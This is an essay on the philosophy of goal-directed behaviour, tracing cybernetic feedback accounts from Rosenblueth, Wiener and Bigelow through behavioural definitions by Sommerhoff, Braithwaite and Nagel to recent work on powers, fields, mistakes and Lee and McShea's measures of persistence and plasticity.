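| Purposeful or random | Can one interpret the act as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite correlation with another object or event? | A homing torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
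| Feedback or no feedback | Do signals from the goal modify the act while it is under way? | The torpedo has feedback, a snake striking at a frog does not |
| Predictive or not | Does the thing act on where the goal will be? | A cat runs to where the mouse is going, an amoeba just follows the source |
| Order of prediction | How many paths does it have to foresee? | One for the cat, two for throwing a stone at a moving target, more for a bow and arrow |

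Only purposeful behaviour with feedback counts as "teleological" in their vocabulary.

The first division rules out the ball in the bowl, whose energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. But it rules out too much, because a vulture soaring toward a carcass on rising air also counts as passive, so the question of its purpose never comes up.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of "purposeful" was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept it because they regarded purpose in voluntary action as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. In their example, someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles follow. This is an odd foundation for a study of inputs and outputs, because it depends on what happens inside the person.

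"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, then describes purposeful behaviour without it. Its example of a snake striking at a frog can be reconciled with both statements, because the snake needs a signal from the frog before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for any later signal to alter it. Its other example is harder to reconcile. A machine that cannot detect light may be set to hit a lamp, and such a machine never receives a signal from its goal, although whoever aimed it did.

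The orders of prediction are the most speculative part of their account. They argued that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about distance but not about time. They thought a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be one of the differences between people and other mammals. They offered no experimental evidence for this.

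### Negative feedback in numbers

Suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 65 miles per hour and the car is going 70. The device subtracts 70 from 65, gets an error of −5, and reduces the fuel. At 60, the error would be +5 and the device would add fuel. The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error. With positive feedback, the device would add fuel when the car was already going too fast.

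The cruise control detects only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory in *The Things We Do*, points out that someone who knows the setting can therefore predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use, because the fuel has to vary with every hill to keep the speed the same. Speed and fuel use, which can both be read off dials, correspond to James's fixed end and varying means.

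Feedback can also defeat itself. As a simplified case, suppose that the device makes one correction per second, and that each correction changes the speed by a fixed multiple, k, of the error:

new speed = old speed + k × (65 − old speed)

Each correction therefore multiplies the gap between the car's speed and 65 by 1 − k. From a start of 70, the speeds (rounded) are:

| k | Start | After 1 second | After 2 | After 3 |
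|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 57.5 | 76.3 | 48.1 |

With k at 1.5, the car overshoots but settles. Above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last. Delay can cause similar trouble in real machines. The error may have reversed by the time a correction takes effect, so the correction adds to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this as badly damped feedback becoming positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. (Damping, such as friction, takes energy out of a swing.) They imagined a machine chasing a moving light. It turns too far, turns back even harder in response to the light, and misses after a series of wider and wider swings.

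They saw the same thing in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Wiener (1948) called this condition "purpose tremor" in *Cybernetics*. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. It was a good hypothesis, but Ross's warning about learning machines applies to it, since very different mechanisms can produce the same swing.

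### Is feedback something an observer can see?

Rosenblueth and colleagues said that their method omits a thing's structure and internal organisation, and they called this omission fundamental. Yet they defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which sounds like a fact about internal organisation. The usual diagram of a feedback system shows three internal parts: a sensor that measures the present state, a comparator that works out the error, and an effector that acts on the error.

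They have a reasonable defence. An experimenter can detect feedback without looking inside the system, by moving the target and watching whether the torpedo turns. If she removes the frog once the snake has started to strike, the strike continues as before, which shows that feedback isn't guiding it. Feedback is detectable even in the cruise control with k at 2.5, although the car gets further from 65 all the time. Anyone who recorded its speeds could calculate that 65 is the one speed at which it would stop making corrections.

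But the ball in the bowl passes these tests too. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force that pulls the ball back is proportional to its distance from the lowest point, just as the cruise control's correction is proportional to its error. The ball lacks a separate signal that carries the error and a separate store of energy for the signal to release, but those are facts about internal workings. If the definition refers only to the pattern of correction, it includes the ball. If it also requires the signal and the store of energy, it is a mechanistic account, and calling it a study of behaviour is misleading.

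Later writers have tended to read the 1943 account by Rosenblueth and colleagues as mechanistic. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) called it that in the title of *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* treats feedback as a step toward "a thoroughly materialistic model" of purposeful behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that protein is prominent in animals, whereas machines are mainly metal, but an animal and a torpedo can still have the same kind of feedback loop.

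### The exchange with Taylor

In October 1950 Philosophy of Science (1950) printed Taylor's criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in a single issue.

Taylor pointed out that on the 1943 definition a static object, such as a lamp post beside moving traffic, "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He was right, but his objection only slightly weakens the account, because its first division excludes objects that supply no energy.

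His complaint about the word "correlation" was much more serious. A purposeful act is supposed to end in a definite correlation with another object or event, but the 1943 paper uses the word only once and does not define it. Taylor observed that, in the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. An empty motorboat that runs aground with a jammed rudder supplies its own energy and ends in a definite relation to the bank. The definition excludes it only by requiring that the boat can be interpreted as directed to the bank, which is what the definition was meant to explain. The narrower class of teleological behaviour does exclude the boat, because it would not have corrected its course if someone had moved the bank.

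Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without quietly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that sinks a ship has also made a noise, used up its fuel and destroyed itself. We call the sinking its goal because we know that the navy that fired it wanted to sink the ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to all or nearly all of their paper. Their main argument was that, for purpose to be a scientific notion, we must be able to recognise it from the act, without speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. If a car is chasing a man down a road to run him over, they asked, what important difference does it make to the analysis whether a person or mechanical controls are steering?

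This position is more consistently behaviourist than the 1943 paper, which appealed to the physiology of voluntary acts. It is also persuasive about the chase itself. But a murderous driver who fails today may try poison next week, while the mechanical controls will not. A behaviourist can accept this difference because it is a difference in behaviour, but must then observe far more than one chase to identify the purpose. The reply does little to resolve the motorboat case.

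In his rejoinder, Taylor acknowledged that the reply had removed some of his difficulties. He also accepted the criticism that he had never said what he meant by purpose, and proposed analysing it in terms of the agent's beliefs and desires. The belief need not be conscious. Taylor said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. People do not usually have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

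Taylor also pointed out that Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis in 1917, including thermostats and steam-engine governors, and that in 1914 Stevenson Smith had collected many cases of self-adjusting things and described them without using the notion of purpose. Smith later helped Ross build the maze-running machine.

Taylor had the better of the argument over the 1943 wording. His own proposal works well for people and would explain why a torpedo has no goal, but it is hard to apply to simple organisms and machines. If a mere readiness to sit down counts as a belief, it is not obvious why *Stentor* or even a thermostat should lack beliefs. If belief requires more than that, most of the animals in Russell's book would have no goals. Taylor's approach was also unusual. Simon (1976) reports in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* that most of those who worked on these problems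 tried to replace words like "goal" and "purpose" with non-teleological ones.

### Pursuing what does not exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that if a system is to attain a goal, it needs signals from the goal at some time. The philosopher Israel Scheffler attacked this premise in 1959. People search for things that do not exist, and something that does not exist cannot send signals. An explorer who spends years looking for the Fountain of Youth has a goal if anyone does, but no fountain has ever corrected his course. This is known as the problem of the missing goal-object. (Scheffler raised a separate problem about behaviour that fits several goals equally well.)

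The objection applies to ordinary searches as well as to the fountain. Misplaced car keys exist, but they send no signals to someone searching the wrong drawer. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* uses lost keys to make the point that past experience, not a future event, guides such a search.

One reply is that the signals need not come from the goal. Suppose a thermostat is set to 40°C in a house whose furnace cannot heat it above 25°C. The house never reaches 40°C, but the thermostat still runs the furnace continuously because it compares a reading of the present temperature with a stored setting, which engineers call a reference level. Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to this view at the end of their paper, where they defined the error as the difference between the thing's present state and the final state, without mentioning signals. The reply also avoids backward causation,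 since the setting and the reading both exist now.

This deals with goals that are states of the system or its surroundings, such as a temperature, but the explorer is a harder case. No reading gives his distance from the Fountain of Youth, so he cannot tell whether he is getting closer. He must have some description of the fountain that he can use to test and reject each spring he finds. A feedback theorist can accept this and call the description an internal model. But that is a representational account, so the theorist has given up the idea that control by feedback is enough.

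A stricter behaviourist might say instead that the explorer *would* respond to signals from the fountain if it existed. That seems right for the fountain, but it helps less with the many people who have tried to square the circle with ruler and compasses. The construction is impossible, so it is unclear what anyone would do if they found it.

One could also change what counts as the goal. If a torpedo chases a decoy that sounds like a ship, there may be no ship for miles, but the noise is real, so one can say that the torpedo was pursuing the noise all along. This is quite plausible for torpedoes but absurd for the explorer, who was not looking for a rumour.

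### The homeostat and the tortoises

An ordinary feedback device cannot correct itself if it is wired backwards. An automatic pilot that moves the ailerons the wrong way will make a slight roll worse and worse until the plane crashes. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used military surplus parts to build a machine that could recover from this kind of fault. He called it the homeostat, and the British Library (2016) dates the first entry about it in his notebooks to 19 November 1946.

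Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents moved the other magnets. With some settings the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there if someone pushed them, but with others they moved away from it faster and faster. Ashby added a switch to each unit that started to step round when the magnet had swung about 45 degrees. Every step changed the strength or direction of the incoming currents, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch stopped when the magnet came back. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

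In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand in a single unit. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and the switch went through three bad settings before it found a good one. In another test he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found a stable setting with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it.

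Ashby called this property ultrastability. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as double feedback. One loop runs between the system and its surroundings, and a second changes the first whenever some essential quantity goes out of bounds. The homeostat can therefore change how it makes corrections, whereas a thermostat can only make more or fewer of them. This gives the homeostat more plasticity, but a new setting is no more likely to work than the last, and the machine keeps no record of which settings have failed.

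It also bears on how much an observer can learn from outside. Someone who could see only the magnets would find that the same push had one effect in the morning and the opposite effect in the afternoon, for no visible reason. Ashby argued that if an isolated, deterministic machine settles into one regular way of behaving and later into another, some hidden variable in it must have jumped to a new value in between. An observer can therefore infer from behaviour that there is a hidden switch, but not whether it is mechanical or neural.

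Ashby speculated that a homeostat on wheels could be made to seek light. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle later tested the idea in a simulation that kept to the original design, and found that adding units lengthened the time taken.

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had by then built simpler light-seekers. His "tortoises" of 1948 and 1949 were three-wheeled vehicles with a shell, a light sensor that turned with the steering, and a control circuit with only two valves. In the dark, a tortoise kept turning its front wheel as it drove, so it wandered in loops and the sensor swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise headed for the light. A very bright light made it turn away. If the shell hit something, a contact closed and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it came free. The electric dog and James's iron filings could not free themselves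 from obstacles this way.

The tortoise's response to light also depended on its battery. The bright lamp in its hutch repelled it when the battery was full but attracted it when the charge ran down, so it went in and recharged. An animal's response to food depends on its hunger in much the same way.

### Whose purpose is it?

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, in a critique of cybernetics first published in 1953, accused cyberneticians of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it. Feedback explains how it uses information to steer, but Jonas thought that an animal acting with a purpose must have, besides senses and limbs, a need or concern that makes it matter whether the action succeeds. An animal has such needs because it exists only as long as it keeps taking in food and air. A torpedo has no such needs, so it makes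 no difference to the torpedo whether it hits the ship.

The torpedo that turns on the ship that launched it gives some support to defining purpose as control by feedback, since it is steering toward something while plainly not serving the navy's purpose. Jonas could answer that it is a tool that has gone wrong, like a hammer that hits a thumb. That answer seems too hasty, because a hammer does not adjust its course to follow the thumb.

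In another defence, *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* concedes that a human operator sets the goal of a thermostat or a cruise control, but argues that living things differ because their reference levels originate inside them. A passenger can ask a driver to slow down, but the driver has no "coast" button as a cruise control does. The American engineer William T. Powers, who developed this theory of behaviour with two colleagues from 1960, supposed that organisms contain a hierarchy of control systems.

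The difference is real but proves little. Gluing a thermostat's dial so that nobody can turn it does not give the thermostat a purpose of its own. Something outside an animal can also sometimes change the animal's settings. For example, a bacterial toxin that causes a fever raises the temperature that the animal's body maintains, and the animal shivers to reach it. Powers conceded in 1978 that none of the qualitative arguments about inner purposes, including his own and the 1943 paper's, had settled the issue.

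A better defence is that something can have a goal even if the goal came from someone else. A soldier who takes a hill because his officer told him to still has the goal of taking the hill. Jonas would reply that the soldier had his own reasons for obeying, and the torpedo has none. But this shows only that the torpedo does not care about its goal, and having a goal in the wide sense does not require caring about it. Jonas's objection is strong against the claim that feedback is *all* there is to the purposes of animals. But if the claim is only that a torpedo has a goal in the wide sense, his objection is mostly a proposal to use the word more strictly.

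Walter's tortoise is a slightly harder case for Jonas because it acts to keep itself running. But a tortoise with a flat battery stays undamaged until somebody plugs it in, whereas a starved animal dies and decays, so by Jonas's standard the tortoise has nothing to lose. A robot that had to keep finding scrap metal to replace its corroding parts, and fell apart if it stopped, would be a much harder case.

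## Can persistence and plasticity define a goal without looking inside?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow never quite settled whether feedback is a pattern in what a system does or a kind of machinery inside it. Between 1950 and 1961, three writers tried to define goals by patterns of behaviour. They relied on two notions, plasticity and persistence, which go back to James's fixed end and varying means. Tugby (2024) gives neat definitions of both in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is persistent if it makes changes to stay on course when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise stop it. Neither definition uses a word like "purpose" or "want". If such definitions work, saying that a falcon's goal is to catch a vole just means that its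 flight is plastic and persistent with respect to catching voles.

### Three definitions and a thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C. The indoor temperature is always the outdoor temperature plus whatever the furnace adds, which is at most 25 degrees.

| Outdoors | Furnace adds | House |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| −5 | 25 | 20 |
| −10 | 25 | 15 |

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), compared a system's response with the circumstances it has to cope with. When a chicken pecks at a grain, the grain's position determines where the beak has to land and, through the chicken's eyes, where the chicken aims. If the grain had lain further left, the chicken would have aimed further left. A clockwork chicken that always pecks the same spot might hit this grain too, but would have missed it anywhere else.

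Sommerhoff calls what the real chicken has *directive correlation*. His definition requires an earlier event that affects both the circumstances and the response. If that event had been different, within some range, both would have changed, and the new response would still have led to the goal in the new circumstances. For the thermostat, the earlier event is a change in the weather. A cold front that lowers the outdoor temperature from 15 to 5 degrees also cools the house slightly, which makes the thermostat run the furnace harder. The furnace then keeps the house 15 degrees warmer than outdoors, which is right for the cold day but would be too much for the mild one.

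In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite asked which outside conditions would allow a system that starts in a given state to reach the goal. He called the set of these conditions the behaviour's *variancy*, and the behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. If the goal is 20 degrees, the thermostat's variancy contains every outdoor temperature from −5 to 20. A furnace that could add 35 degrees would extend the range down to −15, so one behaviour can be more plastic than another. Someone who knows the variancy can also predict how warm the house will be tomorrow without a detailed forecast, provided the outdoor temperature stays within the range.

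The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked at how the parts of a system offset changes in one another. As Tugby explains in *Teleology*, Nagel's 1961 analysis starts with a system S, a distinctive state G of that system, and the parts A, B and C on which G depends. Suppose S is in G and one part changes enough that S would leave G if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. S is *directively organised* toward G if, over some range of primary variations, its parts adjust so that S stays in G or heads back to it.

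Nagel also allowed for changes in the surroundings, which a definition must do to cover the thermostat. When the outdoor temperature drops from 15 to 5 degrees, the house would cool to 10 if the furnace still added only 5, so the furnace adds 15. The definition doesn't specify how the parts compensate, so it covers kidneys and sweat glands as well as furnaces. Nagel thought the choice between describing such a process by its goal and by its causes was largely a matter of emphasis.

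### The ball gets in

The thermostat meets all three definitions, but so does the ball in the bowl. A push determines both how far the ball moves from the lowest point and how strongly it is pulled back, as directive correlation requires. The variancy includes every push too gentle to send the ball over the rim. In Nagel's terms, the displacement is a primary variation, because the ball would stay away from the bottom if no force arose to return it.

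Nagel therefore added the condition that the variables must be independent of one another, which Tugby traces back to Sommerhoff. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, because no law of nature connects the two. The thermostat passes for the same reason. If someone cuts the wire to the furnace, any outdoor temperature can occur with any amount of heating. The ball fails because, in a given bowl, its distance from the bottom fixes the force on it, and there is no connection to remove that would let the two vary independently.

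While the governor is attached, however, the position of its arms and the engine's speed are related about as strictly as the ball's distance from the centre and the restoring force. Nagel needs a reason to imagine the governor detached but not the bowl removed, since on a flat plate the ball could be any distance from the centre with no restoring force. The obvious reason is that the governor is a separate part with its own job, whereas the ball has no such parts. This is a good reason, but it depends on how the system is built. Someone who records only the engine's speed and the position of the arms will see two quantities that change together, as they do with the ball, and will have to take the engine apart to find out that they are independent.

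So Nagel excludes the ball by looking inside, though only for separable parts, regardless of what they are made of. By the standards of a strict behavioural account, his account is already mechanistic.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, thinks behaviour is enough to exclude the ball. He defines a goal as a state that something has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach, and denies that the ball is persistent. If the bowl has maze-like barriers inside it, the ball gets stuck on the way down, whereas a hungry rat in a maze with food at the centre would go round the barriers or climb over them.

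The rat and the ball do behave differently here, but it is less clear that the ball and the thermostat do. A thermostat whose furnace has broken down is stuck too. Both the ball and the thermostat recover from some disturbances but not others, and Kodaj's test happens to use one from which the ball doesn't recover. He could consistently reply that the thermostat has no goal either, but that would bring his definition closer to Tolman's, which also left out most machines.

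Tugby suggests another response, which is to accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. Braithwaite and Nagel had already said that systems can be more or less plastic and persistent. The ball returns only from places inside the bowl, and if someone puts it on the floor it stays there, whereas a homing missile can recover from a huge variety of changes. This is probably the best response for anyone determined not to look inside, but it means giving up on a definition that separates things with goals from things without.

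Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that even judgements of degree face a problem, because plasticity depends on how finely one describes the starting points. Kodaj illustrates this with a defective rat that finds the food from one entrance but wanders aimlessly from all the others. If changing the position of a single molecule at the successful entrance counts as making a new starting point, the rat can now reach its food from two starting points, and moving more molecules adds as many others as one likes.

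Kodaj answers that the start and the finish must be described at the same level of detail. This resolves the rat example, because if a difference of one molecule makes a new starting point, it also makes a new end point, so the many starting points no longer lead to one end. But we still have to choose a level of detail, and any numerical measure of plasticity will depend on that choice.

### Goals that a system never reaches

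Braithwaite thought that people learn a behaviour's variancy from cases in which it reached its goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called this kind of theory one of "trial and success". It is little help in identifying the goal of behaviour that has never succeeded. Israel Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Even if the door never opens, the dog is clearly trying to get out.

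The natural repair is to define the goal by what *would* happen. For example, if the door opened, the dog would leave. Sommerhoff had put his definition this way from the start. Nagel sometimes did the same, as when he wrote that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently if the blood had contained more or less water. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals. Any behavioural account needs them, and not only to explain failures. A thermostat corrects nothing on a day when the temperature never changes, but nobody thinks it lacks a goal that day.

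Nissen objected that the counterfactuals may not match the goal. In Tugby's version, there is a hard frost outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold and decides to stay, so according to the definition it was never trying to get out. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" would make the definition of a goal circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" would also make it circular, though less obviously, because the ideal conditions are those in which nothing puts the dog off leaving.

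Douglas Ehring's 1984 case is harder because the failure is systematic. A bird of prey tries to kill its victims but regularly only wounds them. It would do the same if a different mouse ran by, so judged by its actual and possible behaviour, its goal is to wound.

Some goals are out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with the animal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, mention a bird migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. A counterfactual handles this case quite well, since the bird would breed there if the ground were still suitable.

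This account cannot handle strictly impossible goals such as squaring the circle, for which the variancy is empty. The variancy is also empty for trisecting every angle with ruler and compasses, so the account cannot distinguish a person pursuing one of these goals from a person pursuing the other. Also, on the standard logic of counterfactuals, a statement whose "if" clause is impossible is automatically true, so "if she squared the circle, she would publish the proof" and "if she squared the circle, she would burn the proof" are both true.

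### The same trouble with fragility

Philosophers have had almost the same argument about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. On the simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Tugby shows in detail how the counterexamples to such analyses resemble the older counterexamples to behavioural accounts of goals.

C. B. Martin described a wire connected to a machine that cuts off the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call the machine a fink. Similarly, a cat may be crouching at a hole to catch a mouse, even though its owner would offer it fresh salmon the moment a mouse appeared. Nissen had described cases like this more than a decade before Martin, including a man who wanted to unlock a door but would have given up if the lock had looked intimidating.

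David Lewis tried to exclude finks by stipulating that the thing keeps whatever inner property underlies its disposition throughout the process. In the cat's case, we suppose that it keeps certain psychological and physical features while the mouse runs. A behaviourist can hardly accept this repair, because it requires specifying those features.

How something behaves, or would behave, is not enough to establish its dispositions. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium. The rods act as an antidote to the disposition. Tugby suggests that Ehring's bird could be a similar case if its prey casts confusing shadows that spoil its aim. Behaviour can also suggest a disposition that is absent. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but, when struck,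 makes a noise that annoys a man nearby so much that he tears it apart. Because the dish would break if struck, it mimics fragility, much as Ehring's bird mimics an animal that wants only to wound.

Woodfield considered adding to the definition that the behaviour would end in the goal if there were no obstacles. Nobody could list all the obstacles in advance. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the added condition means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome.

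The parallel counts against completely replacing talk of goals with talk of what would happen. It counts less against the idea that goals are a matter of behaviour. There is no agreed analysis of fragility either, yet people still treat glasses as fragile. If goals are no worse off than fragility, a behaviourist can say that having a goal is being disposed to behave in a plastic and persistent way, and treat the individual counterfactuals as fallible tests for that disposition. Kodaj defines goals in roughly this way.

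### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby goes further and argues that the disposition is a real property of the system, or a "power", which explains the counterfactuals rather than consisting in them. A cube of salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. Likewise, the dog can have a power directed at leaving the cave even if the door stays shut, and because of that power it would leave in many situations where the door opened. Failure is then no special problem, since things often have powers they never exercise.

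It is still puzzling how anything can be directed at an event that never happens. Some philosophers compare powers with thoughts, which can also be about things that do not exist. Others treat the directedness as basic and do not try to explain it. Tugby answers that a power is directed at a type of event, such as dissolving, and that the type exists even if no such event ever occurs. This is a form of Platonism, which is a fairly large commitment to make in order to explain the behaviour of a dog at a door.

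Kodaj objects to the general idea that powers are teleological. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it does not strive to repel them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. Tugby can largely avoid this objection by counting only the powers of complex systems that are plastic and persistent. But then plasticity and persistence distinguish goals from other powers, which again raises the question of how much plasticity is enough. Tugby concedes that if the threshold is low, nearly every power might count. He also concedes that it is not entirely clear whether powers can account for goals that are impossible to achieve.

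A more basic complaint is that the theory may not explain much. Saying that the dog would leave because it has a power directed at leaving tells us nothing new about the dog. The theory offers an answer to what makes the counterfactuals true, but an investigator would still have to open doors to discover the power. On this view, the dog's behaviour is evidence of its goal but does not constitute it, so Tugby's account is not strictly behavioural.

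### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock hold that a goal-directed thing is always inside a larger "field" that directs it. For example, a bacterium swimming toward sugar is inside a gradient, with the sugar most concentrated at its source and thinning out with distance. This gradient covers a far larger region than the bacterium does. If a current carries the bacterium off course, it is usually still inside the gradient and can find its way again. It can also start from anywhere in the gradient, so the size of the field explains both persistence and plasticity.

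The theory suits a behaviourist in one respect, because an observer can measure a field without looking inside the bacterium. It resembles Holt's suggestion that a creature's purpose lies in its relation to the lamp it swims toward. The theory does not exclude a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, since the bowl surrounds the ball and guides it there. Babcock can accept this result, because he already accepts goal-directedness throughout the non-living world.

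In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object that organisms respond to "markers", or signs of things in the field, rather than to the things themselves. The worm *C. elegans* lives on rotting food, where some bacteria are good to eat and others cause disease. It finds food by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worm approaches them and risks infection.

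McShea and Babcock could answer that the smell is itself the field. They would find it harder to explain why worms that used to approach the smell avoid it after a bad experience. The bacteria and the smell are the same as before, so the change must be in the worm. Similarly, a thermostat behaves differently in the same weather when its dial is turned from 20 to 15. A field can explain how something stays on course, but the course depends partly on the thing itself.

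### Can behaviour show that something has gone wrong?

The infected worm has made a mistake, and several recent writers think the older definitions left out the possibility of mistakes. Barandiaran and Rama direct this criticism at theories that identify goals with attractors, the states a system tends to settle into. If a goal were simply where a system ends up, the system could never fail to reach it, and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die.

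Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made a related objection to Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infection. Nagel would apparently have to say that the immune system's goal is then to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents. It recognises them by their surface molecules, and goes wrong when molecules on the body's own cells are indistinguishable from these.

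Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect a wound directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. This sequence is a quick and usually reliable sign of a wound, but a fatty deposit in an artery can expose it too. The platelets then form a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery.

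A behavioural account that identifies a goal with the outcome reached most dependably will tend to pick a marker over the thing it marks, and so miss some mistakes. Such an account can treat departures from the usual pattern as mistakes. Platelets usually produce clots at wounds, so a clot on a fatty deposit counts as one. But suppose someone puts a lamp next to a thermostat. The thermostat warms up and shuts off the furnace, and the house cools to 14 degrees. This is a mistake if the thermostat's goal is to keep the house at 20 degrees, but a success if its goal is to keep its own sensor at 20 degrees. The second goal fits more of the thermostat's behaviour, since it covers days with and without the lamp, so the account will tend to choose that goal and find no mistake.

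When an animal learns from a mistake, its behaviour can reveal the mistake, because the standard it uses to correct itself leaves traces there. The worm that stops approaching the deceptive smell shows that the smell was not what it was after, or at least not all of it. Young male zebra finches also correct themselves, learning to sing by imitating their fathers and practising thousands of times. Hill and colleagues cite recordings in which certain neurons are more active after attempts that come closer to the father's song. Those recordings required looking inside the bird, but anyone can hear the direction of the corrections by comparing early songs with later ones.

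Barandiaran and Rama build this sort of sensitivity to failure into their account. They hold that a goal must shape an action from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking in order to find it. The action must also adjust to disturbances and end differently depending on whether it succeeds. After a failure, the agent improves its method, tries another, or turns to something else that makes sense given its other goals. A faulty washing machine that repeatedly runs the same programme does none of these things. Barandiaran and Rama remark that behaviourists might call all these possibilities dispositions. An experimenter could test most of them by making an action fail and watching what follows.

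Correction is a limited standard because it depends on the signal that does the correcting. If the worm learns from feeling ill, illness is another marker, and something could presumably imitate that too. Many systems also never correct themselves in the relevant way. Platelets do not learn to leave fatty deposits alone, and Ehring's bird, as he describes it, goes on wounding its prey.

For these cases Hill and colleagues appeal to survival, and ask only for agreement that organisms have goals such as feeding and fighting infection. Barandiaran and Rama base the standard on how living things maintain themselves. The heart ought to pump blood because the other organs depend on this, and they think an animal's habits depend on one another in a similar way. Anyone can observe whether an animal survives, but the pattern of pursuit does not show that survival is the right standard, because an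 animal can pursue an outcome persistently and by many routes even if the outcome kills it. The standard has to come from the organisation of the body, as Barandiaran and Rama propose, from the animal's evolutionary history, or from a prior decision about what counts as doing well.

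## How can goal-directedness be measured?

Once we have decided what goal an animal has, we can still ask how strongly its behaviour tends towards that goal. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Tugby suggested in discussing the ball in the bowl, it should be possible to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed two numerical measures, one for persistence and one for plasticity. The measures do not depend on McShea's theory of fields. He and Jong Gwan Lee put off defining goal-directedness and worked with systems that most people already consider goal-directed.

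### Counting moves and measuring paths

A creature that wanders at random along a line makes about half of its moves toward any given point. The share of moves toward a goal therefore shows little until one allows for chance. Lee and McShea define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share of moves toward the goal that something moving at random would make in the same place. R is a simple null model, meaning a description of what the system would do if it had no goal. P is 0 for a creature that does no better than chance and 1 for a creature whose every move brings it closer.

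Suppose a beetle on a twig makes 70 of its 100 moves toward a leaf at the tip. It can only go forward or back, so R is 0.5 and P is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.4. If the beetle were at the edge of a grid, where only one of its three possible moves led toward the leaf, R would be a third, and the same 70 moves would give a P of 0.55. In a corner where every possible move leads toward the leaf, R is 1 and P is undefined, which is sensible because no beetle could show a preference there.

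Lee and McShea can measure persistence without pushing the beetle off course. They reason that a disturbance only leaves a creature in a new place, so they count moves toward the goal from any place. This makes persistence much easier to measure, but it leaves out part of the older idea. A beetle could have a high P on a bare twig and still give up at the first obstacle.

Their measure of plasticity uses the lengths of whole journeys:

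Q = 1/S

S is the slope of a line fitted to a graph of path length against starting distance. If beetles that start 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from a leaf typically walk 20, 40 and 60 centimetres to reach it, the slope is 2 and Q is 0.5. If they walked straight to the leaf, the slope and Q would both be 1.

Sommerhoff and Braithwaite asked whether a system can reach its goal under a range of conditions. Lee and McShea point out that on a line or a flat surface even a random walker eventually reaches the goal if nothing stops it, so they ask how directly a creature gets there. They compare the creature with a perfectly direct one rather than a random walker, because the lengths of random walks vary too much to give a stable slope.

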